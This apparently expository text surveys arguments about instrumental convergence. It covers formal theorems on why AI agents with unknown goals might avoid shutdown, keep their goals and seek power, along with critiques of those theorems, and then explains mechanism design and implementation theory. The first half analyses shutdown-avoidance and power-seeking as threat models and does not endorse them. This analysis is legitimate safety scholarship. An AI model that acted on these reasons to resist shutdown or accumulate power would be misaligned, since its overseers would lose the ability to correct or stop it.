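The forecasts so far have started from an objective that the forecaster knows at least in outline, but someone who knows nothing about an agent's objective may still expect certain behaviour. A stranger at an airport could be flying anywhere, but probably won't throw away their passport. An *instrumental goal* is something an agent pursues because it helps to reach a further goal, and the *instrumental convergence thesis* is the claim that some instrumental goals help with most further goals. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro defended it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom did so in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The instrumental goals they propose include survival, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking and acquiring resources. Survival, for example, helps an agent whether it wants to make paperclips or calculate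 the digits of π, because it can do neither once it has ceased to exist.

Bostrom's statement of the thesis, quoted in Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), starts with a claim about what would be useful to an agent. It holds that attaining a convergent goal would make an agent more likely to get what it ultimately wants, across many different aims and circumstances. Bostrom then infers a forecast, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such goals. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the claim about usefulness requires an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and doubts that the existing accounts support the alarming versions of the thesis. The formal versions avoid the question of what promotion is by comparing expected utilities.

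### Counting end states

In the simplest argument for the thesis, an agent will end up permanently in state A, B or C. It has two possible actions: one leads to A, and the other leads to a later choice between B and C. The forecaster has no idea how the agent ranks the three states, and so treats all six rankings as equally likely.

| Ranking, best first | Better action |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | First |
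| A, C, B | First |
| B, A, C | Second |
| B, C, A | Second |
| C, A, B | Second |
| C, B, A | Second |

The second action is best in four of the six cases, a probability of 2/3. In general, if an action keeps k of n end states open and the only alternative leads to the rest, that action is best with probability k/n. If shutdown is one end state among a hundred, an agent with a random ranking will avoid it 99 times in 100.

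Here the forecaster can predict the agent's next move with some confidence but has no idea whether the agent will finish in B or in C. This is the reverse of the chess example, where the forecaster could predict the result but not the moves.

The count treats every ranking as equally likely and assumes that the forecaster divides possible futures the same way the agent's goals do. Most objections to the thesis are objections to one of these assumptions.

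### Permuting the rewards

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) extends the count to *Markov decision processes*, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The model has a finite set of states, each with a reward. In each state the agent picks an action, which determines either the next state or the probability of each possible next state. A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ, where the *discount rate* γ lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for a patient agent.

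They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let R(s) be the reward in state s, and V(s) the highest expected total of discounted rewards that the agent can get starting from s. Then

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V(s) − R(s)],

where the average runs over the reward functions that the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in s already, which the agent can't influence. The factor in front keeps the total finite as the agent becomes more patient.

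Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has power 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can settle immediately in either of two states will pick the better one, so its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With three states to choose from, its power is 3/4.

These figures depend on the distribution of rewards. If only the shutdown state carries a reward, an agent has the most power when it is already shut down, which is absurd for a general measure of power. Turner and colleagues therefore look for statements that hold across distributions, which requires a definition of "most". Permuting a reward function assigns the same rewards to different states. In the example above, the rewards 10, 3 and 0 can go to A, B and C in six ways, and the second action is best in four of them. The same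 is true of any three distinct rewards. A comparison holds for most reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations agree with the comparison as contradict it. The definition treats distributions over reward functions the same way.

The first theorem compares two states, A and B. If relabelling the states turns everything the agent could do from A into something it could do from B, then B gives the agent at least as much power as A for most reward functions. The second theorem compares two actions that lead into separate regions, which the agent can enter only by those actions. If one region contains a relabelled copy of the other, then the action leading to the larger region is at least as likely to be optimal for most reward functions.

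The proof swaps the reward of each state in the smaller region with the reward of its counterpart in the larger one. This turns any reward function that makes the smaller region strictly better into one that makes the larger region strictly better. No two reward functions turn into the same one, so at least as many make the larger region strictly better as make the smaller region strictly better.

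Exact copies are rare outside toy examples. The main theorem of Turner and colleagues makes a weaker assumption, but it applies only to agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future. The time such an agent takes to get somewhere doesn't affect this average, which depends only on the cycle it settles into. Most reward functions favour actions that lead to larger sets of possible cycles. Shutdown is a single state that leads only to itself, so these agents tend to avoid it when they could settle into several other cycles. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, one move may take the player into a ghost and end the game, while the other moves leave thousands of final cycles within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although hardly any of them resemble the game's real scoring.

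Turner and colleagues conjecture from this that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They say their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI system would seek power.

### When more power is a detour

The two theorems are not equivalent, because the action that leads to more power is not always the one more likely to be optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's 2022 doctoral thesis, gives a counterexample with two actions. One leads to a state with power 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while the other leads to a state with power 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3.

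An example with three towns along a road gives the same numbers. Traffic runs one way, from the first town through the second to the third, and a traveller can settle in any of them. The traveller is very patient, and the value of each town is an independent random number between 0 and 1. At the start, the traveller chooses between a road to the first town and a road straight to the second. The traveller's power is 3/4 in the first town, where all three towns are still available, and 2/3 in the second, where only two are. But a traveller whose favourite is the second or third town should go straight to the second, because the other road means spending a day in a town they like less. Only the third of travellers who like the first town best should go there.

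Power in this sense measures how good an agent's prospects are once it reaches a position. The agent's choice also depends on what it gives up on the way there. Forecasting that choice therefore requires knowing which positions lead to which others and how long each move takes, and a ranking of positions by power doesn't include this information.

The formal definition also credits an agent with options it would almost certainly never find. In one sense, anyone who can buy a lottery ticket has the power to win, since some ticket will. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with two rooms that each offer an astronomical number of possible actions. In the first room, half of the actions lead to one end state and half to another. In the second, one action leads to a third end state, one to a fourth, and all the others to a fifth. The second room gives an agent more formal power because it has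 more end states. But an agent that explores at random will almost certainly never discover the two special actions, so the first room is more useful to it. Turner and colleagues suggest measuring power by the policies an agent can find. By that measure, an agent that searches better than the forecaster may head for a position that looks like a dead end to the forecaster.

### Which positions give more power?

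Tarsney aims to defend the thesis without assuming that goals are discounted rewards. In the model, an agent moves through a decision tree with finitely many outcomes. A *lottery* assigns a probability to each outcome, and the agent's position at any point is the set of lotteries it could still bring about. A *random agent* represents the forecaster's ignorance of the agent's goals. It maximises expected utility, with a utility function drawn from a distribution that favours no outcome over another and rules out no pattern of preferences except complete indifference.

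A ranking of positions can then predict the random agent's choices at three strengths. In *weak* convergence, the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower. In *strict* convergence, it is more likely to choose the higher one, and in *absolute* convergence, it chooses it with probability 1. The prediction must hold for every distribution that meets the conditions, since the forecaster doesn't know which one is right.

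Tarsney compares four ways of saying that position Y gives more power than position X.

| Meaning of "more power" | What Y offers | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery in X, and others | Strict |
| Interiority | Every lottery in X, with room to adjust each one in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | A relabelled copy of every lottery in X, and others | Weak |
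| Permuted interiority | A relabelled copy of every lottery in X, with room to adjust each one in every direction | Strict |

Under interiority, every agent that isn't indifferent among the outcomes wants Y. Suppose X gives three outcomes fixed chances of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and Y also lets the agent move up to ten percentage points from any outcome to any other. Whatever the agent prefers, it can then shift some probability from a worse outcome to a better one. If the outcomes are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to it, X is worth 0.65 and Y is worth 0.75, so the agent would accept a risk of up to 13 per cent of the worst outcome to get from X to Y. Money and computing power are roughly like this, since they help with nearly anything. With mere inclusion, the agent may have no use for the extra lotteries, so it might not accept any risk to get them.

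Survival fits the inclusion pattern. A dead agent has no choices, so only one lottery is available to it. A living agent could bring about roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it also has other options. Free information, like the traffic news on the way to the airport, fits too, because an agent that has it can still choose any lottery it could have chosen without it.

But most real choices close off some possibilities and open up others. Permuted inclusion applies to many more choices, since the lotteries in Y need only match those in X after the outcomes are relabelled, but it supports a weaker forecast. In Tarsney's example, one action gives three outcomes chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other action lets the agent choose between chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If the labels of the first two outcomes are swapped, the single lottery matches the first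 of that pair, so the second action gives more power. But agents that prefer the first outcome to the second will take the first action, agents with the opposite preference will take the second, and the two preferences are equally likely. The additional lottery benefits only agents that would have chosen the second action anyway.

Tarsney uses a choice between two kinds of influence to prove that no definition can rank every pair of positions. With four possible outcomes, for example, an agent in one position can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. In the other position, it can raise one outcome's chance to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each.

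| Agent | Values of the four outcomes | Strike one out | Raise one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is content with almost any outcome wants to guard against the one bad one, while an agent that wants just one thing would rather raise its chances of getting it. A forecaster who doesn't know the agent's goals can't rule out either kind, and can't tell which position a random agent will probably choose without knowing which kind is more common. So an agent that seeks power in general may still be unpredictable when it has to choose between different kinds of power.

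The forecast is sharper for agents that could gain *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No position is better for any agent, whether it is easy or hard to please. Expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. An agent with a good chance of gaining it will be tempted to try, unless it already expects to do very well without it or the attempt would set back its goals too much. In a world where many agents hold each other in check, no agent has such a chance, and the thesis predicts much less. How much convergence matters therefore depends partly on how far ahead of everyone else the agent will be, which has to be forecast separately.

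An agent can seek power in this sense without taking it from anyone. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they will all accept any topping one of them suggests, so each has absolute power over the pizza. The example does not extend to agents that want different things and refuse to defer, and the theorems do not cover how such agents would treat each other.

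### Random desires and ordinary choices

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, is more sceptical. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow is very unlikely to try to become one, because the attempt would take time that Gallow values more than the money. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on what must be given up, the chances of success and the alternatives. Gallow adds that if power means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then it is useful by definition. But free birthday candles are useful in the same way, and nobody predicts that superintelligent machines will collect them. Tarsney replies that a random agent will do more than accept extra power when it has to give up nothing. It may take a real risk to get it, as in the calculation above.

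Gallow's own model spreads the forecaster's probabilities over all possible desires. It assigns each complete course of events a random value, independently of the others, from a distribution symmetric around the same mean. A course of events includes the agent's own choices, so an agent may care how it reaches a result as well as what the result is. Under these assumptions, the agent is as likely to prefer one complete plan to another as the reverse. When it faces n options, each has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being the best. With three options, that minimum is a quarter, however the forecaster describes them.

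Even so, random desires do not make every option equally likely to be chosen. Gallow finds three biases, one of which is towards actions that leave less to chance, if the values follow a bell curve. An action with a certain result may be wonderful or dreadful to the agent, while an action with four equally likely results averages over them, which halves the spread of its expected utility. With three or more options, those with the wider spread are more often the best, and also more often the worst. Gallow sees no reason to think that this favours gaining technology or intelligence, because an agent that improves its own mind may find it hard to predict what it will do next.

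The second bias is towards keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent can change its desires in a way that would make it choose prize *a*. If it keeps its present desires, it can later choose *a* or *b*, whichever it likes better. There are three possible outcomes: it changes its desires and gets *a*, keeps them and gets *a*, or keeps them and gets *b*. If each is equally likely to be its favourite, it keeps its desires two times out of three. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow's result is narrower than the claim they dispute. It describes only what an agent will probably choose in this kind of decision, while it still judges by its present desires.

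The last bias is towards actions that leave more choices for later. For example, if an agent is offered a different prize every day and the game ends when it takes one, it will probably wait on the first day, because the first prize is unlikely to be better than all the others. Gallow accepts the counting argument here but denies that it amounts to a bias towards survival. Suppose an agent can stop and stay alive, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Far more plans begin with playing than with stopping, so an agent with random desires will probably play.

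That result requires the model to treat "safe after five rounds" and "safe at once" as separate outcomes that the agent values independently. An agent that cares about what it will do with the rest of its life would value the two about equally and would have no reason to pick up the gun. Random desires over complete courses of events are a fair way to represent total ignorance, but few agents that anyone has reason to build would care so much about how an outcome was reached.

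An agent's first step can also be predictable when its preference among complete plans is not. Suppose an agent has ten complete plans, nine of which begin with acquiring better technology, and each is equally likely to be the best. The agent will begin by acquiring technology nine times in ten, even though it is as likely to prefer any one plan to any other as the reverse. When critics of a draft pressed the point about early gains in control, Gallow was not at all confident about what random desires would favour in the case they had in mind. An option can open up more choices while leaving more to chance, so the biases may conflict, and Gallow called it a difficult question which would be stronger. Gallow also told critics that they should object to how the model spreads probabilities over desires, and asked them for a better distribution. The challenge is fair, because anyone who forecasts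 that agents will "probably" do something has to specify what the probability is taken over.

### What would help and what an agent will do

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that are often conflated in the instrumental convergence thesis. *Goal realization* is the claim that certain things would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. *Goal pursuit* is the claim that many agents are likely to pursue those things. *Catastrophic goal pursuit* adds that they will do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad also values fairness, the welfare of others and the rule of law, and so would not rob a bank even with no risk of arrest.

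A defender can answer that the second theorem of Turner and colleagues is already about what agents pursue. It compares the actions that are best given everything the agent values, and an objective that includes fairness is one more reward function to count. This answer works within the model, but it depends on assuming that a scrupulous objective is no more likely than the same objective with its rewards shuffled, and Thorstad mainly objects to that assumption.

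The theorems also have no bearing on the third claim. An agent that resists shutdown need not seize anyone's resources, and an agent that puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals may be trying to save whales. The count doesn't measure how much power an agent will want or whom it will harm to get it.

Thorstad's Dreamland example challenges how the theorems divide up the future. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent does nothing but count sheep. It can move freely among them but can never leave. If the network has 98 states and there are two end states outside it, then Dreamland contains 98 of the 100 places where the agent could settle, and most reward functions favour going in. Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorems can either accept that most agents would enter, which gives designers an easy way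 to make agents harmless, or say that a sensible agent would see the 98 ways of counting sheep as much the same. If they choose the second answer, they can infer little from the number of states, either in Dreamland or in the original shutdown case.

The second answer is surely right, and it weakens the theorems as general forecasts. It does less damage to Tarsney's inclusion result. For an agent that cares only about the world outside, Dreamland and shutdown are equivalent, since in both it has no further influence and faces a single lottery over what happens outside. If it stays out, it can get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it can often find a better one. This holds however many things it could do in Dreamland. The forecaster does have to assume that the agent's goals concern the outside world, but this is far less than knowing what the goals are, and it is a safe assumption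 about most agents that people build to get things done.

Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about an agent by permuting its values. Someone who could help an old lady across the street or rob her might value the two outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who thinks robbery mildly good and helping terrible. Half of the permutations favour robbery, yet it isn't plausible that the helper could easily have had those values. Adding blackmail and murder as options makes three-quarters of the permutations favour a crime, without making the helper any more dangerous. An AI system that learns its values from reasonably good training may also be unlikely to cause harm, even if most permutations of those values favour harmful actions.

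Turner and colleagues had conceded part of this. They wrote that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice, because designers try to specify good rewards, but they thought it might be hard to specify rewards that avoid bad power-seeking. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022, also a chapter of Turner's thesis), Turner and Tadepalli count the settings of a decision-making procedure instead of imagined values. A procedure is *retargetable* if someone can redirect it from one outcome to another by changing a setting, as engineers often can with a training process. Their argument doesn't require the agent to be optimal.

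The three-state example shows why optimality matters so little. Suppose an agent heads for its favourite state 60 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of its two actions by tossing a coin. It takes the action that keeps two states open with probability 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/2, which is 0.6. Even an agent that always heads for the state it likes least would take that action two times in three, because each of the three states is equally likely to be its least favourite and the action leads to two of them. Turner and Tadepalli also prove that as the power at stake grows, a larger share of the settings lead to power-seeking. These results weaken the objection that real agents are imperfect optimisers, which Turner and colleagues raised against their own work. Thorstad's objection still holds, because designers do not choose settings at random.

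Thorstad's confidence that training will produce decent values rests partly on weak evidence. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, refused when Thorstad asked whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. But a system's answer to a question may not match what it would do if it could act, and experiments that let trained systems act are a better test.

A forecaster can combine the two considerations. Suppose that A, one of the three end states, is shutdown. The forecaster thinks training has a 70 per cent chance of giving the agent a firm preference for shutdown when its designers want it, and that if training fails, every ranking is equally likely. The agent will then avoid shutdown with probability 0.3 × 2/3, or 20 per cent, instead of the 67 per cent that counting alone gave. With a million other end states instead of two, the probability rises to just under 30 per cent,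 which is its upper limit. Thorstad is right that a long list of bad options adds little to the danger when training works, but when training fails, such a list makes avoidance of shutdown close to certain. Whether 30 per cent is reassuring depends on the stakes. Tarsney remarks that a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

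## Which outcomes can a set of rules guarantee?

A forecaster who cannot find out what agents want may still be able to choose the rules they act under. Economists normally start from an institution, such as a market or a voting system, and forecast what it will produce. Maskin's Nobel Prize lecture, *Mechanism Design* (2007), describes the reverse. The designer decides which outcome would be best in each situation, then looks for rules under which a forecaster would predict that outcome. *Implementation theory* studies when such rules exist. It grew out of a dispute in the 1930s about whether central planners could do as well as markets. The economist Leonid Hurwicz was frustrated that neither side had defined its terms, and he defined them in papers published in 1960 and 1972.

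In Maskin's main example, an energy authority must choose one fuel for two consumers. Alice cares about convenience and Bob about safety. Both also give the future little weight in state 1 and a lot in state 2, so their rankings of the fuels depend on the state. Both consumers know the state, but the authority doesn't.

| Rank | Alice, state 1 | Bob, state 1 | Alice, state 2 | Bob, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
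| Best | Gas | Nuclear | Nuclear | Oil |
| Second | Oil | Oil | Gas | Gas |
| Third | Coal | Coal | Coal | Coal |
| Worst | Nuclear | Gas | Oil | Nuclear |

The authority wants a fuel that both consumers rank first or second, which is oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. A *social choice rule* is a list like this one, of the desired outcome or outcomes for every state the designer thinks possible. Suppose the authority asks for the state, follows the answer if Alice and Bob agree, and tosses a coin between oil and gas if they don't. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she always reports state 2. Bob prefers oil to gas in both, so he always reports state 1. The coin therefore decides every time, and the authority gets the right fuel half the time.

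A mechanism *fully implements* a social choice rule if, in every state, the outcomes a forecaster would predict are exactly the ones the rule prescribes. *Partial implementation* requires only that the desired outcome be one of the equilibrium outcomes. Either way, the prediction depends on a solution concept, which is an assumption about how the agents reason and play. Maskin and Sjöström (2002) point out in *Implementation Theory* that the designer cannot pick this assumption to suit the purpose, because it has to be true of the agents.

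### The revelation principle

There are infinitely many possible mechanisms, but the *revelation principle* makes it unnecessary to check them all for partial implementation. Given any mechanism and any equilibrium of it, in which an agent of type t plays the strategy s(t), the designer can build a *direct mechanism*, in which each agent reports a type and the designer plays s for the reported type on the agent's behalf. If an agent of type t could gain by reporting t′ while the others report truthfully, it could also have gained in the original mechanism by playing s(t′) instead of s(t), so s(t) would not have been an equilibrium strategy. Truth-telling is therefore an equilibrium of the direct mechanism, and it leads to the same outcome as the original equilibrium.

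If no direct mechanism can achieve an outcome with truthful agents, no other mechanism can achieve it in equilibrium. Allan Gibbard stated this principle for dominant strategies in 1973. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) traces a close counterpart to the Soviet researchers Burkov and Lerner, who published it in 1970.

But the principle shows only that truth-telling is one equilibrium. *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules* (Serrano, 2003) gives an example with two agents who both know which of two states holds. Each agent gets 1 from the outcome the designer wants in that state and 2 from the outcome meant for the other state. If their reports of the state conflict, the designer imposes a third outcome that gives them both 0. When both tell the truth, each gets 1, and an agent who lies alone gets 0, so truth-telling is an equilibrium. When both lie,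 each gets 2, and an agent who tells the truth alone gets 0, so lying is also an equilibrium, and both agents prefer it to truth-telling.

Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, doubt that honesty is the obvious thing for agents to expect of one another when the agents' interests conflict with the designer's. Their doubt counts against one defence of relying on the truthful equilibrium. A manager may want a team to work hard while its members would rather shirk. If the manager's scheme has an equilibrium in which they all shirk and lie about it, the members can be expected to choose it.

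When all the agents know the state, partial implementation requires almost nothing. Palfrey (1995), in *Implementation Theory*, describes an "agreement mechanism" for three or more agents. The designer asks every agent to report the state and follows the majority report if at most one agent dissents. No agent can change a unanimous result alone, so every unanimous report, true or false, is an equilibrium for any social choice rule. A designer who wants a reliable forecast therefore needs full implementation or a solution concept that leaves agents little room for choice.

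### Dominant strategies

Forecasts are most reliable when a mechanism gives every agent a dominant strategy. The best-known example is the *second-price auction*, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

Suppose a painting is worth 100 to one bidder. If the highest rival bid is 80, any bid above 80 wins the painting for 80, a gain of 20. Bidding 90 instead of 100 would change nothing, and bidding 70 would lose the painting and the gain. If the highest rival bid is 120, the bidder could win only by bidding more than 120, and would then pay 120 for something worth 100. The bid affects whether the bidder wins, but not the price they pay if they do. Bidding 100 is therefore at least as good as any other bid, whatever the rivals do.

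If the other bidders value the painting at 80 and 60, we can forecast that the first bidder will win and pay 80. In an auction where winners pay their own bids, the first bidder would want to bid just above the highest rival bid, so someone better at guessing rivals' bids would do better. In a second-price auction, guessing well doesn't help a bidder whose rivals bid truthfully.

The auction has other Nash equilibria. If the bidder with a value of 60 bids 200 and the other two bid nothing, that bidder gets the painting free even though someone else values it more, and no bidder can gain by changing only their own bid. Novikov notes that mechanisms with truthful dominant strategies often have such equilibria. A forecaster can usually disregard them, because they require agents to choose a strategy that is sometimes worse than telling the truth and never better.

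Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended Vickrey's idea to public decisions. In a *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) mechanism, the designer picks the option with the highest total reported value and charges each agent for the loss its presence causes the others. Suppose three neighbours must choose between a park, worth 70 to Priya, and a library, worth 40 to Tom and 20 to Eva. The park wins by 70 to 60. Without Priya, the others would have got the library, worth 60 to them, so she pays 60 and is 10 better off. If Tom claims that the library is worth 60 to him, it wins by 80 to 70. Without him, the park would have won, and Priya and Eva would have got a total value of 70 instead of 20, so he pays 50 for a library worth 40 to him.

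In general, an agent's true value for the chosen option, minus its payment, equals that true value plus the values the others reported for the option, minus an amount that the agent's own report cannot affect. The agent therefore wants the option with the highest sum of its own true value and the others' reported values, and the designer will pick that option if the agent tells the truth.

VCG works only if each agent values an extra unit of money the same however much they have. Maskin and Sjöström add that the payments generally don't balance. Priya's payment of 60 has to leave the neighbourhood, because if Tom got a share, he could raise that share by claiming the library was worth 49 to him. The guarantee also covers only agents who act alone. If Tom and Eva agree to report 100 each, they get the library and pay nothing.

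Without money, rules can guarantee much less. The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem* applies to rules that pick a single outcome and can pick any of at least three. If agents may rank the outcomes in any order, the only such rule that always makes truth-telling a dominant strategy is dictatorship, which always picks one particular agent's favourite.

Under points voting, a voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences. With four candidates, each voter gives 4 points to their favourite, then 3, 2 and 1 to the others. One voter ranks them A, B, C, D, and two others rank them B, A, C, D. B wins with 11 points to A's 10. If the first voter pretends to rank B last, B's total falls to 9 and A wins. Maskin and Sjöström recall that Jean-Charles de Borda, who devised the method in the eighteenth century, knew about this weakness and meant the method only for "honest men".

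The theorem has exceptions when there are only two outcomes, or when the designer can rule out some preferences. In a majority vote between two candidates, voting for the one you like less can never help you. Truth-telling is also dominant when neighbours set the temperature of a shared hall to the median of their reported ideals, provided each neighbour likes a temperature less the further it is from their ideal in either direction. Someone whose ideal is above the median doesn't change the result by exaggerating upwards, and reporting a figure below the median can only move the result further from what they want.

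### Nash equilibrium and Maskin's condition

Designers can guarantee more outcomes if each agent knows the others' preferences and correctly predicts what they will do. Serrano thinks this is most plausible when there are few agents and they know each other well, like the two sides of a building contract. The energy authority can then let Alice choose a row and Bob a column at the same time.

| | Bob picks left | Bob picks right |
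|---|---|---|
| Alice picks top | Oil | Coal |
| Alice picks bottom | Nuclear | Gas |

In state 1, Bob prefers oil to coal and nuclear to gas, so left is dominant for him. Alice expects left, prefers oil to nuclear, and picks top. In state 2, Alice prefers nuclear to oil and gas to coal, so bottom is dominant for her. Bob expects bottom, prefers gas to nuclear, and picks right. Each state has a single equilibrium, which gives the fuel the authority wants. The authority never wants coal or nuclear power, but it needs them in the table. In state 1, for example, Alice would still like gas, but she would get nuclear power if she picked the row that contains gas.

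Maskin found in the 1970s which rules a designer can implement in this way. A social choice rule is *Maskin monotonic* if, whenever it prescribes outcome *a* in one state, it also prescribes *a* in every other state where no agent ranks *a* lower relative to any other outcome than in the first.

Any rule that a mechanism fully implements in Nash equilibrium has this property. In the original state, some set of equilibrium strategies leads to a, and no agent can get an outcome it prefers to a by changing its strategy alone. If a has not fallen in any agent's ranking relative to the outcomes that agent could reach this way, the same strategies are also an equilibrium in the new state. Full implementation allows no unwanted equilibria, so the rule must prescribe a there too. The energy rule passes the test because oil falls below coal and nuclear power in Alice's ranking between state 1 and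 state 2.

King Solomon's rule, which gives a baby claimed by two women to its real mother, is not monotonic. Serrano calls the women Ann and Beth. Each most wants the baby herself, but the real mother would rather see the other woman have it than see it cut in half, while the impostor would rather see it cut. If the real mother is Beth instead of Ann, "Ann gets the baby" stays at the top of Ann's ranking and rises above "cut the baby" in Beth's. Because that outcome falls in neither ranking, a monotonic rule that gives Ann the baby when she is the mother must also give it to her when Beth is. Solomon's rule gives it to Beth in that case, so no mechanism can fully implement the rule in Nash equilibrium.

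In the Bible, Solomon succeeds because he threatens to cut the baby in two and then awards the baby to the real mother when she gives up her claim. Serrano objects that Solomon changed the rules during play. An impostor who had foreseen this change would have given up her claim too.

Ordinary pricing can also fail the test. Moore and Repullo imagine a bridge that, in one state of the world, is worth 1 to every household and, in another, is worth 100 to one household and still 1 to the rest. The original plan to build the bridge and share the cost is no less attractive to anyone in the second state, so a monotonic rule must keep that plan and cannot charge the household that values the bridge at 100 any more than before.

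Monotonicity is nearly enough by itself to make a rule implementable. Maskin proved that with at least three agents, a designer can implement any monotonic rule that also satisfies *no veto power*, which requires the rule to allow an outcome if all the agents, or all but one, rank it first. When three or more agents divide money, no two can rank the same division first, so no veto power holds automatically.

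The proof constructs a mechanism that works for every such rule. Each agent reports the state. If all the reports agree, the designer carries out what the rule prescribes for that state. If exactly one agent dissents, it may name another outcome, but the designer grants this only if the outcome would be no better for the dissenter in the state that the others reported. An agent therefore gains nothing by dissenting when the others are telling the truth. If everyone reports the same false state and the outcome is wrong as a result, monotonicity ensures that some agent can name an outcome that passes this test and that it prefers in the true state. Xiong (2023), in *Rationalizable implementation of social choice functions*, calls this agent a whistle-blower. The mechanism needs at least three agents because, with only two, the designer can't tell which one is dissenting when their reports conflict.

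The remaining case, in which several agents dissent, is less convincing. Each agent also names a whole number, and whoever names the highest chooses the outcome. Anyone not already getting their favourite outcome wants to name a higher number, so this case usually has no equilibrium. Serrano acknowledges that critics find this device unnatural, and defends it as a method of proof. More realistic mechanisms may exist for particular problems.

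Monotonicity also explains the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, because any rule that makes truth-telling dominant must be monotonic. Suppose such a rule picks a, then switches to b after one agent's ranking changes without lowering a relative to any other outcome. The agent must have preferred a to b before the change, or it would have gained by reporting the new ranking. It still prefers a to b, so it would now gain by reporting the old ranking, which contradicts the assumption that truth-telling is dominant.

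Suppose everyone ranks a first and b last, and b then moves to the top of the agents' rankings one agent at a time. The choice switches from a to b at some agent's turn. Serrano shows that if there is a third outcome and agents may have any ranking, monotonicity makes that agent a dictator. In that setting, a designer who insists on a single outcome in each state gains nothing by using Nash equilibrium instead of dominant strategies. Using Nash equilibrium helps when the designer can exclude some rankings, as the energy authority can, or would accept several outcomes.

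### Sequential mechanisms

A designer can implement many more rules by letting agents move in turn and assuming that they think ahead. In a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, the agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium from every point that the game could reach. This excludes empty threats, because no agent can plan an action that would be against its interests when the time came.

*Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) illustrates this with an example by Oliver Hart and John Moore. A seller has an item worth 14 to a buyer if its quality is high and 10 if it is low. The buyer and seller can both see the quality, but a court cannot. They want a contract under which the buyer always pays the true value. This rule is not monotonic, because buying the item for 10 is at least as attractive when it is worth 14 as when it is worth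 10, yet the rule then requires a price of 14.

The buyer announces the quality. After "high", the buyer pays 14. After "low", the seller can accept 10 or challenge the announcement. If the seller challenges, the buyer pays a fine of 9 and can then take the item for 6 or refuse it. If the buyer takes it, the seller receives both the 6 and the fine. If the buyer refuses, the seller also pays a fine of 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the item.

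| True value | Buyer's gain from taking the item at 6, before the fine | Buyer's gain from refusing, before the fine | What the buyer does | Seller's result from a challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 8 | 7 | Takes it | 15 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 | Refuses | −4 |

The seller gets 10 by not challenging, so he challenges only if the announcement is false. A buyer who lies about a high-quality item gets 8 − 9, or −1, while an honest buyer gets 14 − 14, or 0. The buyer therefore tells the truth, and in theory nobody pays a fine.

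Moore and Repullo prove that this method works for almost any rule if the designer can divide something everyone wants, like money, among the agents. Three stages are enough. With only two agents, the designer may also need to be able to waste some of the money. Their general mechanism is much more complicated than the example, with several agents moving at once, and they offer it to show "what is possible, not what is realistic".

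### Settling for almost the right outcome

A designer can also get around Maskin's condition by accepting a small chance of the wrong outcome. Matsushima (1988) and Abreu and Sen (1991) independently proved that, with three or more agents, this allows the designer to implement almost any rule in Nash equilibrium. Serrano explains why. Suppose the rule prescribes a lottery that gives every possible outcome at least a tiny chance. If any agent's preferences differ between two states, there is some slight change to the lottery that the agent likes in one state and dislikes in the other. The original lottery has therefore fallen in that agent's ranking, so monotonicity no longer requires the rule to keep prescribing it.

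Serrano designs a mechanism of this kind for Solomon. Each woman reports twice who the mother is, and also names a number that is used to settle certain disagreements. If every report names Ann, she gets the baby with a probability of, say, 99 per cent, and otherwise the baby is cut in half. Beth can raise Ann's chance to 99.5 per cent by changing only her second report. If Beth is an impostor, she prefers the cut and leaves her report alone. If she is the real mother, she changes it, so a unanimous lie is not an equilibrium. If the women's first reports differ, everybody dies, so neither wants to change her first report alone.

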